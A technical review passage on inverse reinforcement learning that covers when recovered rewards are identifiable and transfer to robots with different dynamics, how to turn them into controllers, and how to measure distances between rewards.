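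Training on AIRL's reward earned about 41% of the return that training on the true reward did, so the recovered reward was useful but far from equivalent. The two state-only methods' small lead over AIRL doesn't mean much, since Ni and colleagues used a different forward learning algorithm and appear to have copied AIRL's score from the earlier paper. Their scores still matter here because the two methods reached them without recorded actions.

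In a second test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall of a small maze. Afterwards, only AIRL with a state-only reward reliably found the goal. The state-action rewards had encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On an unchanged Half Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with the expert's 1,811.

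### Later criticism of AIRL

Others have had trouble reproducing AIRL's results. Ni and colleagues rebuilt it with a newer forward learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). Even after much tuning, AIRL's policies reached only 0 to 19% of the expert's score on four standard simulated robots.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With SAC and several policy updates for each classifier update, they came close to the expert's performance on four simulated robots, three of which Ni and colleagues had also used. But they learned from about a million recorded steps, while Ni and colleagues had at most 16 trajectories, which may explain much of the difference in results.

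In five transfer tests with mazes and ants, rewards learned with SAC did poorly in the changed environment, even though imitation had been good. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by learning the reward with PPO, an older algorithm, and using SAC only to train the new policy. That policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

They attribute the problem to SAC's entropy bonus, which adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the source dynamics. Their proof assumes that the learner receives this bonus but the demonstrator does not. In the original proof by Fu and colleagues, both receive it, so the extra term doesn't arise. Matching the learner's entropy bonus to the demonstrator's would therefore probably help, but this is hard when the demonstrator is a person.

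Zhang and colleagues also showed that the decomposability condition doesn't always determine the reward. In their example, the middle of three states leads to itself or to either end state with equal probability, and the end states can't be left. All three states are linked, yet the reward isn't determined. The original proof fails when transitions are random, because an action then determines only the average potential of the next state.

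In another example, three squares are in a row. From any square, one button puts the robot on the middle square, and the other puts it on the left or the right square with equal probability. If the squares have potentials of 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, both buttons lead to an average potential of 1. A state-only reward can therefore contain this shaping undetected, which raises the left square's reward relative to the right's. Neither button favours left or right, so the demonstrator never reveals which side they prefer, and a second robot that can steer to either side would need that information.

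Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the rank of $\mathbf{P}-I$ must be one less than the number of states, where $\mathbf{P}$ is the matrix of the demonstrator's average transition probabilities. This doesn't fix the problem, because the three squares meet this condition too, since all rows of $\mathbf{P}$ are identical. The condition constrains only how the demonstrator moves on average, not how the effects of the actions differ, which is what matters.

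The exact condition is in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Behaviour fixes a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if a constant is the only potential for which

$$\Phi(x)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot \mid x,u)}[\Phi(y)]$$

is the same for every action $u$. The two-button robot passes this test and the three squares fail it.

### Rewards that depend on actions

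If the demonstrator also dislikes effort, the true reward depends on the action. The formula of Belomestny and colleagues implies that even a perfect recording of one expert then determines the reward only up to shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why by counting unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the values of the states.

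According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a state-action reward transfers to new dynamics only if it is known up to a constant, so knowing it up to shaping isn't enough.

Cao and colleagues prove that two recordings determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator has the same reward in both and either the discount factors or the dynamics differ enough. In the button example, crossing the wires shows which reward the demonstrator has, because someone who likes pressing A for its own sake will keep pressing it, while someone who wants to be in G will switch to B.

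Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a test. Let $E$ be the matrix that assigns the potential of state $x$ to every pair $(x,u)$, and let $P^0$ and $P^1$ be the matrices that average the potential of the next state under the two dynamics. The columns of $E-\gamma P^0$ then generate every shaping term that is possible under the first dynamics. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the two recordings fix the reward up to a constant if and only if

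$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\; E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

The combined matrix has $2|\mathcal{S}|$ columns, but its rank is at most $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$ because constants belong to both sets of shaping terms. It reaches that maximum only if the two sets have nothing else in common. The original and crossed buttons reach it, while two copies of the same robot do not.

The same work extends the test to more than two experts and to dynamics estimated from data. It also shows that the reward can remain undetermined when there are exogenous variables, which change regardless of what the agent does, such as the light in a room.

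### When both experts fit and the reward is backwards

The rank test requires perfect knowledge of each expert's policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example of how badly misleading the test can be when only recordings are available. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the recovered reward is the true reward with its sign reversed.

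- **First expert.** The next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. Since the actions have no effect, the expert chooses at random, and would do the same under the reversed reward.
- **Second expert.** The next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to $0.25+\beta$.

The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, but if $\beta$ is 0.01, it takes roughly 50,000 recorded choices in state 0 to tell the reward from its reverse. The second expert takes the better action there about 50.2% of the time, and would take the same action 49.8% of the time under the reversed reward.

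Now consider a new robot on which one action in state 0 stays there, the other leads to state 1, and state 1 is permanent. With the true reward, an entropy-regularised robot leaves state 0 with probability 79% at each step. With the reversed reward, the probability is 4%. Averaged over the two starting states, the robot loses about 4.81 out of a possible discounted total of 16.2, entropy bonus included. The whole loss comes from runs that start in state 0. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a loss of about 1.14. The dynamics described here reproduce the stated 4.81.)

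### Measuring the angle between two dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In a two-state example, if constants are ignored, a perfect recording under one set of dynamics narrows the possible rewards to a line. A real recording is finite, so the line widens into a band. A second recording under different dynamics gives another band, and the true reward should lie where the two overlap. The overlap is small when the bands cross at a right angle, but when they are nearly parallel it is long and can contain rewards far from the true one.

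The angle of crossing is the *second principal angle* $\theta_2$ between the two sets of shaping terms. The first principal angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The rank condition says only that $\theta_2$ isn't zero. Suppose each expert comes within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible total under the recovered reward. Then on any new robot with the same states and actions, the policy learned from that reward loses at most

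$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the task and the entropy bonus. For the original and crossed buttons, $\theta_2$ is about 84 degrees. For the two experts in the counterexample with $\beta=0.01$, it is about 0.4 degrees, which makes the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ over 40,000 times larger.

Two robots' dynamics can look very different and still have an angle of zero between them. For example, one robot might drift to state 0 three quarters of the time and another a quarter of the time. If the actions have no effect on either robot, the second recording adds no information to the first. An engineer who wants an informative second recording should change what the actions do.

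The guarantee is more limited with a single expert. The recovered reward transfers approximately to dynamics close to the expert's, meaning the largest principal angle is small. This supports the common hope that a reward will still work on a robot with a slightly heavier arm or a little more friction.

The guaranteed bounds are far too loose to certify a robot. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the product of just two factors in the bound is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. The angle seems more useful for comparing recording conditions. In their windy grid world, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds gave larger angles, and with larger angles the recovered rewards transferred better to a south wind and to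 a calm grid with the actions shifted round. The experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert.

### Choosing where to record

Demonstrations usually take more effort than changes to the equipment. A laboratory can add a weight or swap a surface in minutes, but a skilled person then has to perform the task again. Villin and colleagues therefore let the program choose the dynamics for each new demonstration.

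The program measures how much the best policy under each candidate dynamics would change if the estimated reward changed slightly. A large change means that a demonstration under those dynamics would be informative. The program then picks the candidate expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. This calculation needs a rough reward estimate, so the standard version uses the first third of its demonstrations to go through the candidates in turn.

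In the main experiment, each random environment had 20 states and five actions. The program could choose among 10 candidate dynamics and received 100 demonstrations in total. Villin and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the loss on the worst of these, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of candidates. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

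| Method | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each candidate in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL with one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning with one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Varying the dynamics mattered most in the uniform sets, where taking turns was nearly as good as choosing. Choosing well made a clear difference in the mixed sets.

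The last two rows show that IRL did worse than cloning in both kinds of set when the recordings came from only one dynamics, so a reward doesn't necessarily transfer better than a policy. The reward had a separate number for each of the 100 state-action pairs, so it could contain a lot of shaping. A state-only reward might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

In a second experiment, the candidates were 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

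The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. A person would be more likely to stop and ask what was wrong, so this approach may not work with human demonstrators.

These experiments were small and tabular, and the program saw every action the experts took. It also knew the candidate dynamics and how random the experts' choices were. According to the theory, if a new robot depends on a part of the reward that none of the candidates reveals, neither a better choice rule nor more demonstrations from those candidates will help. The remedy is to add a more suitable candidate or collect some data on the target robot.

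### With the actions missing

The theorems on experts and dynamics all assume recorded actions, and a comparable result for states alone is hard to find. The works above leave the state-only case unresolved in general, but we can work out some instances of it from their results.

Where each transition reveals its action, the theorems apply unchanged. When outcomes are random, an engineer who knows the source dynamics can sometimes still recover the demonstrator's policy. In the earlier example, the demonstrator's aim succeeds 80% of the time, and 58% of the recorded attempts end in G. If $p$ is the share of attempts aimed at G, then $0.2+0.6p=0.58$, so $p$ is about 63%, which matches the demonstrator's actual policy. This works as long as no two mixtures of actions have the same outcome probabilities. It fails if the robot can either walk or jump to the same spot, or if the aim's success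 rate is unknown. Density-ratio methods can't make this correction because they don't use a dynamics model.

The rank and angle results don't apply to a robot with a different body, because they compare dynamics that share one set of actions, and a person and a robot arm don't share one. The reward therefore has to be defined on states or transitions. Shaping on transitions is harmless. Under the exact condition for state-only rewards, the demonstrator's actions must be able to separate the states among which the new robot will have to choose.

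The seven people who balanced a long and a short pole were recorded under two dynamics, but the published analyses fitted a separate reward for each pole. A joint fit would have tested whether one reward could explain both sets of recordings, but it could not have revealed preferences about places the people could not reach. If a person's arm is too short to get behind a shelf, the recording contains no evidence about how they would value an object there, and a robot with a longer arm will act on whatever reward the fitting program happened to assign.

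## Turning the reward into a controller for the second robot

The second robot still needs a rule that turns its sensor readings into commands, which the reward alone doesn't provide. An engineer can train a new policy on the reward, use the reward to plan while the robot is running, or start the training from the recovered value function. The engineer can also ignore the reward and have the robot track the recorded states.

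### Training a new policy

The most common method is ordinary forward reinforcement learning. The engineer writes a program that computes the reward's state variables from the second robot's sensors and scores every transition the robot makes. A learning algorithm then uses these scores to improve the policy. Most of this training usually happens in a simulator that models the second robot's masses and motors. The finished policy computes commands very quickly and doesn't need the demonstrations or the reward.

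Learning a controller from the reward takes training, but some of that training can be done on other robots. *H-Zero* (2025) pretrains a walking policy on several humanoids, using one format for their observations and actions. The policy adapted to new humanoids within hundreds of training epochs and did better than policies trained from scratch for thousands. *H-Zero* used a known reward, but nothing in the procedure prevents using a recovered one.

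If the second robot has different sensors, a policy trained on the first robot's readings can't run on it. *Reward as Observation* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy that takes the reward signal as its input. On the second robot, this policy teaches a student policy that acts on the robot's own sensor readings. The teacher provides the right action for each state the student reaches, and the student learns to copy these actions by supervised learning. This was much faster than learning from scratch, but it requires computing the reward on the second robot during training.

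The most common failure is that the controller learns to reach states the recording never covered, where the fitted reward is high but close to arbitrary. With the pole, it might learn to spin the pole faster than any person did. The engineer can end attempts that stray too far from the recorded states, or add the transitions that wrongly scored high to the baseline data and fit the reward again.

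### Planning against the reward

A planner can control the second robot without a trained policy. It uses a model of the robot to predict where different sequences of commands would lead, scores the predictions with the reward, carries out the first command of the best sequence, and then plans again. To change robots, the engineer replaces the model and keeps the reward.

In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) use a planner of this kind in MPAIL, the forerunner of MPAIL2. It searches for actions much as MPAIL2's planner does, but it plans ten steps ahead and none of its candidate actions come from a policy. It averages all the action sequences, with weights that fall exponentially as the predicted cost rises, instead of keeping only the best ones.

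MPAIL replaces the policy in the GAIfO loop with this planner, so the reward is learned together with the planner that will use it.

In simulation, Han and colleagues trained MPAIL and GAIL on four recordings of a car driving to a goal about 14 m away. They then started the car anywhere in a square 40 m wide, facing any direction. MPAIL's planner reached the goal from far more of these places than GAIL's policy did, even though it planned at most 3 m ahead and its model left out wheel slip and suspension. Some of GAIL's cars started near the recorded routes but facing the wrong way, and never left. A version of MPAIL that learned its own model also did better than GAIL, though it took longer paths when it started far from the recordings.

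The real-world test used a small radio-controlled car and a single recorded drive of 240 time steps (12 seconds). The record contained the car's position and its speed relative to its own body, but not its heading, so it takes two successive time steps to tell which way the car was going. Han and colleagues trained each method in a simulator and ran the result on the car without further training.

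| Method | Mean distance from the path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward in a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |
| Demonstrator | | | 1.0 m/s |

These figures come from each method's best five laps. The middle row is the most relevant to reusing a reward. GAIL's policy kept veering off or driving in circles, but a planner using the reward from the same training run did better after some tuning by hand. So a failed policy doesn't prove that its reward is worthless. However, the car was the same kind throughout, and MPAIL's planner never received a model of a different body.

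Planning fails when the model is wrong about something that matters to the task, or when the robot has too many motors for the search to find a good plan. For a simulated ant with eight motors, a ten-step plan contains 80 numbers, and randomly chosen plans are seldom good. MPAIL got the ant to walk, but more slowly than GAIL did.

A mismatch in discount factors can also cause problems. Han and colleagues train the value function with a factor of 0.99, but their planner multiplies later costs by 1.01 per step. They found that the planner never learned the navigation task with a factor below 1. Potential shaping cancels along a trajectory only if the planner uses the discount factor for which the shaping was defined. A reward that contains shaping, as a density ratio does, could therefore lead to different behaviour in a planner with this setting.

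### Starting from the recovered value function

The density-ratio method also produces a value function, and most other inverse methods don't. Uchibe tested whether it speeds up forward learning on the six Atari games and on Reversi. The learner's network computes the value of an action as

$$Q(x,u) = V(x) + A(x,u),$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the action over the average one. Uchibe copied the recovered value function into the $V$ part and left $A$ to be learned. Training used either the game's own score or the recovered reward, and $V$ began either at the recovered values or at zero, which makes four combinations.

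| Reward | Starting value | Six Atari games | Reversi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own | Recovered | Best in all six | Beat all four fixed opponents, but needed up to 55,000 games |
| Game's own | Zero | Slower | Lost to a player cloned from the data |
| Recovered | Recovered | Faster than from zero, but usually a lower final score than with the game's own reward | Fastest learning and most wins |
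| Recovered | Zero | Slower | About as good as with a maximum entropy reward |

The recovered value function helped with both rewards. The recovered reward helped only in Reversi, probably because Reversi's own reward arrives at the end of the game, while the recovered reward scores every position.

An engineer who can't get inside the learner's network can get the same effect by adding $\gamma V(y) - V(x)$ to the reward of each transition. Suppose one learner starts with $Q = V$ and receives the plain reward $r$. Another starts with $Q' = 0$ and receives the shaped reward. When the second learner makes a transition from $x$ to $y$, it corrects its estimate in proportion to

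$$r + \gamma V(y) - V(x) + \gamma \max_{u'} Q'(y,u') - Q'(x,u).$$

Replacing $Q' + V$ by $Q$ turns this into $r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(y,u') - Q(x,u)$, which is the first learner's correction. The two estimates differ by $V(x)$, which is the same for every action, so both learners rank the actions in the same order at every stage. This equivalence is exact for tables but approximate for neural networks.

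Uchibe used the shaped form in the study of the wheeled robot and its green target, but the robot that learned was the same one that had provided the data. In Uchibe's slides, the recovered value function serves as a potential that accelerates learning. Uchibe's final report on the project, *Information theoretic optimization of intrinsic rewards for reinforcement learning*, likewise describes the recovered reward and value as useful for forward learning with shaping.

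The study also illustrates why the value function is harder to move to another robot than the reward. Uchibe built the reward from six features, the direction and apparent size of each target. Any robot with a camera can compute those. The value function used bell-shaped functions of all eight state variables, including the pan and tilt angles of the original robot's camera, so a robot with a fixed camera would have no obvious way to evaluate it.

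Even when the variables match, the old values may be wrong for the new body. If a value is too high, the robot goes there, collects less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. Values that are too low do more harm because the robot may take a long time to try those states. For example, a demonstrator with short arms can do little from a spot behind a shelf, so the recovered value there is low, and a robot with longer arms may be slow to try it. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robot can still learn that policy if it explores enough, but it may not be able to explore that much on real hardware.

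A planner is more sensitive to errors in the value function, because it uses the function to choose actions and doesn't correct it along the way. When Han and colleagues used GAIL's reward in the planner on the real car, adding GAIL's value function made the driving distinctly worse, and the car often turned in circles. In their simulations, by contrast, MPAIL needed both its reward and its own value function to work reliably.

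### Tracking the demonstrated states

If only one robot has to do the task, it can try to reproduce the recorded states directly, as GAIfO does when the robot has the same dynamics as the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) explains that when the dynamics differ, the new robot may have no action that takes it from one recorded state to the next. Matching transitions then gives the robot little guidance, although some of the states it can reach are clearly closer to the demonstrator's than others.

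Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, proposed an early remedy called I2L, the method that came second to TraIRL on the disabled ants. The robot imitates its own best attempts instead of the expert:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the states and its own actions.
2. A critic network scores each attempt by how closely its states resemble the expert's.
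3. A buffer keeps the five attempts with the highest scores.
4. Adversarial IRL trains the policy to imitate the attempts in the buffer.

Every attempt in the buffer is feasible, because the robot has already made it. The buffer also contains actions, which adversarial IRL requires and the expert's record lacks. As the policy improves, better attempts replace the old ones.

Gangwani and Peng gave each method one demonstration of 1,000 states from a simulated robot with normal physics. The learner's simulation had half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. Each table cell gives GAIfO's score followed by I2L's.

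| Learner's physics | Half Cheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as the expert's | 5,082 / 5,240 | 3,122 / 4,107 | 2,121 / 2,751 | 3,452 / 3,320 |
| Half the gravity | 1,518 / 4,155 | 2,995 / 3,547 | 1,683 / 2,566 | 594 / 1,617 |
| Twice the density | −234 / 3,975 | 378 / 1,988 | 440 / 1,999 | 3,667 / 3,319 |
| Three times the friction | 2,883 / 5,554 | 3,858 / 3,825 | 876 / 2,084 | 380 / 1,145 |

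I2L was ahead in ten of the twelve cases with changed physics. It also generally did better than GAIL and adversarial IRL trained with the expert's actions, which makes sense because those actions have different effects under new physics. But the ant still lost at least half its score when gravity or friction changed. All the tests were in simulation, and none changed the shape of the robot's body.

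Desai, Karnan and colleagues applied the same idea to the simulator. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, treat the target as the expert and the simulator as the imitator. Their method, GARAT, leaves the simulator's code alone and changes the commands that go into it. If the real pendulum is heavier than the simulated one, for example, the simulator should receive a weaker push than the policy requested. With $\pi_g(\tilde u \mid x,u)$ as the learned rule that replaces command $u$ by $\tilde u$, the corrected simulator has the dynamics

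$$P_g(y \mid x,u) = \sum_{\tilde u} P_{\text{sim}}(y \mid x,\tilde u)\,\pi_g(\tilde u \mid x,u).$$

A classifier compares transitions from the target with those from the corrected simulator, and $\pi_g$ learns to make them indistinguishable. The policy then trains in that simulator.

For Minitaur, a four-legged robot, Desai and colleagues used a crude simulator as the source and a carefully engineered one as the target. With 1,000 target transitions, the new policy reached more than 80% of the best possible performance, while the next-best method reached at most 50% with 10,000. They did not test on a real robot, although an older version of command correction had produced one of the fastest known walks on a physical Nao humanoid.

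GARAT can be used with a recovered reward, since it improves the simulator in which a policy trains on that reward. It needs far less target data than I2L, which Desai and colleagues say takes millions of interactions. However, GARAT can only reproduce motions that some command produces in the original simulator, and its correction is unreliable in states that the target data don't cover.

More recent methods move a trained policy to a new body with little or no retraining. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) keeps the general-purpose policy $\pi_0$ frozen and steers its choice of actions with a classifier trained on the target robot's successful attempts at a few calibration tasks. The classifier can raise success on other tasks, but only ones that $\pi_0$ had already learned with its original arm. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) uses a small dataset from the target to adapt a world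 model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and steers a policy with a value function. The value function also favours staying near the expert's states, since the policy may become unstable elsewhere. Both methods are worth considering when a working policy for a similar robot already exists, but a state-only recording of a person does not by itself provide a policy to steer.

### How errors in the reward reach the new policy

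Training and planning normally take the fitted reward as given, so any error in it passes into the controller. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of this error is avoidable. In its setting, the source and target have the same states, actions and reward but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and randomness of behaviour. The source data come from an entropy-regularised expert and include the actions. The target data are transitions from any policy, without rewards.

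The usual *modular* procedure fits the reward to the source data, holds it fixed, and then solves for the best policy on the target. The *coupled* procedure solves the source and target equations together, so the target data also influence the fit to the source data.

For example, suppose a value in the source has to satisfy $q = 1 + 0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but the program stops at 9.5. The right side is then 9.55, which leaves a discrepancy of 0.05. The modular procedure doesn't correct for this and can carry the missing 0.5 into the reward. In the coupled procedure, the target equation effectively contains a correction of $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$, which restores the right value. Coupling can't repair errors in the source dynamics, though. If the estimate from the data is 0.89 instead of 0.9, even an exact solution gives 9.09.

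Hao and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds generally for small errors, and they bound the total error of both procedures. The two bounds on the squared error of the target's action values shrink at the same rate, with the square root of the number of transitions, so four times the data halves them. They also note that the coupled procedure won't necessarily do better on every dataset. Its guarantee requires source data that cover the states and actions the target's best policy would use, so it doesn't apply to a second robot whose best route goes through places the demonstrator never went.

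They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes.

| Measure on the target | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared error of state values | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| Squared error of action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Reward lost compared with the best policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The values became much more accurate, but the policy improved by only about 2%. At the other two settings for randomness, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%. A policy depends on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that affects all of them equally has little effect on it. For a robot, the better values might matter more in a planner, which adds them to predicted rewards.

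The method doesn't apply directly to state-only recordings, because its source equation contains the expert's action probabilities. The density-ratio equation could perhaps replace that equation, but the proofs don't cover that case. The setting also excludes a robot with a different set of motors.

### What the designer has to add

A recording of someone else's states can't contain the second robot's own limits and costs, so the engineer has to supply them.

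Torque and joint limits are the easiest to handle. Robots usually come with a standard description file, and *CEI* (2026), a paper on moving demonstrations between grippers and robot hands, reads joint limits and link geometry from such files. Torque and joint limits should be constraints, not penalties. A planner can discard any sequence that breaks them, and a simulator can cap the torque. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example of planning with a recovered reward under constraints in a new environment, where copying the policy directly could produce meaningless behavior.

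The controller needs a separate limit on contact force, because recorded positions don't show how hard the person pressed. If the robot has force sensors, the engineer can penalise force above a threshold. If it doesn't, the engineer can cap the joint torque, which gives rough protection. For example, an 8 cm finger with joint torque capped at 0.4 newton-metres can press with at most about 5 newtons at its tip when moving slowly.

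Energy use also depends on the body. A motor consumes power when it moves a load and also when it merely holds one, so a reasonable estimate for a time step $\Delta t$ is

$$E = \sum_i \big(|u_i \dot q_i| + k_i u_i^2\big)\,\Delta t,$$

where $u_i$ is the torque of motor $i$, $\dot q_i$ its speed, and $k_i$ a constant for the heat it produces. The recovered reward may already favour slow movement, because the person found fast movement tiring. Adding $E$ then penalises effort twice, once for each body.

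A reward known only up to a constant does not determine when a trial should end. In the pole experiment, the experimenters decided this. In the two-state example, the density-ratio method returned rewards of −0.548 for L and 0.452 for G, but −1.548 and −0.548 fit the recording just as well. With the second pair and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in G forever earns −5.48, while ending the attempt earns 0, so a robot that can end an attempt by falling over would learn to fall. The engineer therefore has to choose the constant so that continuing earns a higher return than failing, and should keep the emergency stop outside the reward.

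### When the added terms take over

Whatever isn't a hard limit ends up in a sum such as

$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r(x) - a\,E - b\,\max(0, F - F_{\max}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the recovered reward, $F$ the contact force, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that the engineer chooses. The trouble is that $\hat r$ has no natural units. The density-ratio method returns the reward multiplied by the demonstrator's inverse temperature, which is normally unknown, and a classifier's output depends on how training went.

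Suppose G is worth 1 more than L per step and the robot starts in L. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to G and staying there gains 9 in total. A one-off energy penalty for the move has to exceed 9 to keep the robot in L, but a penalty for holding its position in G only has to exceed 1 per step. If the method returned the reward at half its true scale, a holding penalty above 0.5 per step would keep the robot in L, and its total score would not show that the learned reward no longer affected its behavior.

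On the real car, the costs MPAIL learned ranged from −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 for clean simulated demonstrations. Over a ten-step plan, the total costs of the best and worst sequences can therefore differ by only 0.04, excluding the terminal value. An energy term that varied by 0.01 per step would outweigh this difference, but it would hardly matter with the simulated demonstrations.

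It makes sense to start the weights on the added penalties at zero, raise them one at a time, and record the learned reward separately from the total reward. If a higher weight saves energy while the learned reward stays about the same, the robot has found a more efficient way to do the task. A sharp drop in the learned reward means that the penalty is now determining the robot's behavior.

### Choosing a route

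| Situation | Route | What it needs | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good simulator or safe practice, and commands that must come quickly | Train a new policy on the reward | Many attempts and a reward the target can compute | High scores in states the recording never covered |
| A good model, few motors, and limits that change often | Plan against the reward | A fast computer and usually a value function for the end of the plan | Model errors, or too many motors to search |
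| A target much like the source, and expensive practice | Train from the recovered value function | The same state variables, time step and discount factor | Low values that discourage newly possible moves |
| One target, and no need to reuse the reward | Track the recorded states | Practice on the target and shared state variables | Transitions the target can't make |
| An inaccurate simulator and a little target data | Correct the simulator, then train | Target transitions with their commands | Errors outside the target data |
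| Few demonstrations with recorded actions, and plenty of target data | Fit reward and target values together | The same states and actions on both robots | Better values but hardly a better policy |

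## Testing the reward and the controller

If the second robot fails at the task, the reward may be wrong, the learning algorithm may have optimised it badly, or the simulator may misrepresent the robot. A trial on the real robot can't separate these causes, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only the recordings, then train in simulation, and run the real robot last.

### Predicting recordings the program hasn't seen

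The easiest test is to leave some demonstrations out of the fit and calculate how likely the fitted model makes them. The engineer should hold back whole trials, because neighbouring rows of one trial are nearly identical. In the two-state example, where the demonstrator moves to G 71% of the time, the correct reward gives held-out transitions an average log-likelihood of −0.60, compared with −0.69 for a baseline without preferences. Over 300 transitions the difference adds up to about 28, far more than chance would produce. If a reward scores no higher than the baseline, the engineer has learned nothing about the demonstrator from the fit.

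A good score shows only that the reward explains behaviour on the source robot. In the example with crossed wires, the reward assigned to the buttons predicts the first robot's behaviour perfectly but leads the second robot to the wrong state. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that a test set checks the reward only in situations like those it contains, and optimising the reward takes the robot into other situations. Holding out a whole condition is a more demanding test. Uchibe and Doya did this by fitting a cost to trials with the long pole, solving the forward problem for that cost, and predicting trials with the short pole.

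### Distance from a known reward

In a simulator the engineer can choose a true reward, generate demonstrations from it, and compare the recovered reward with the original. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, since two rewards can differ in scale and shaping and still favour the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove both differences first. Their distance is called EPIC. For a reward on transitions, the first step is

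$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(y,Y) - r(x,Y) - \gamma\, r(X,Y)\big],$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Any potential shaping in $r$ cancels. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

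In the two-state example, the true reward is 1 for being in G, while the log ratios are 0.352 for moving to G and −0.548 for moving to L. With both states equally likely, the formula converts both rewards to 0.45 for moving to G and −0.45 for moving to L, so the distance is zero.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. For this to hold, the transitions used to compute the distance must cover those that the best policies would make.

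STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, treats more rewards as equal than EPIC does, because it also ignores differences in how rewards spread the same average over the random outcomes of an action. This requires knowing or sampling the dynamics. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order under those dynamics, and it bounds the worst-case loss from below as well as above. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

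For transfer, it matters a great deal which transitions or dynamics go into the calculation. Here is the distance between the true reward and the one stored on the buttons:

| Calculation | Distance |
|---|---:|
| EPIC, using only transitions the source robot makes | 0 |
| EPIC, using every combination of button and next state | 0.71 |
| STARC, with the source robot's dynamics | 0 |
| STARC, with the crossed wires | 1 |

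An engineer who wants to know about the second robot should therefore use the second robot's dynamics.

Estimates of the distance between rewards can be poor on continuous problems. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, using a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the sign-reversed reward. The order was right, so such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but their absolute values are unreliable.

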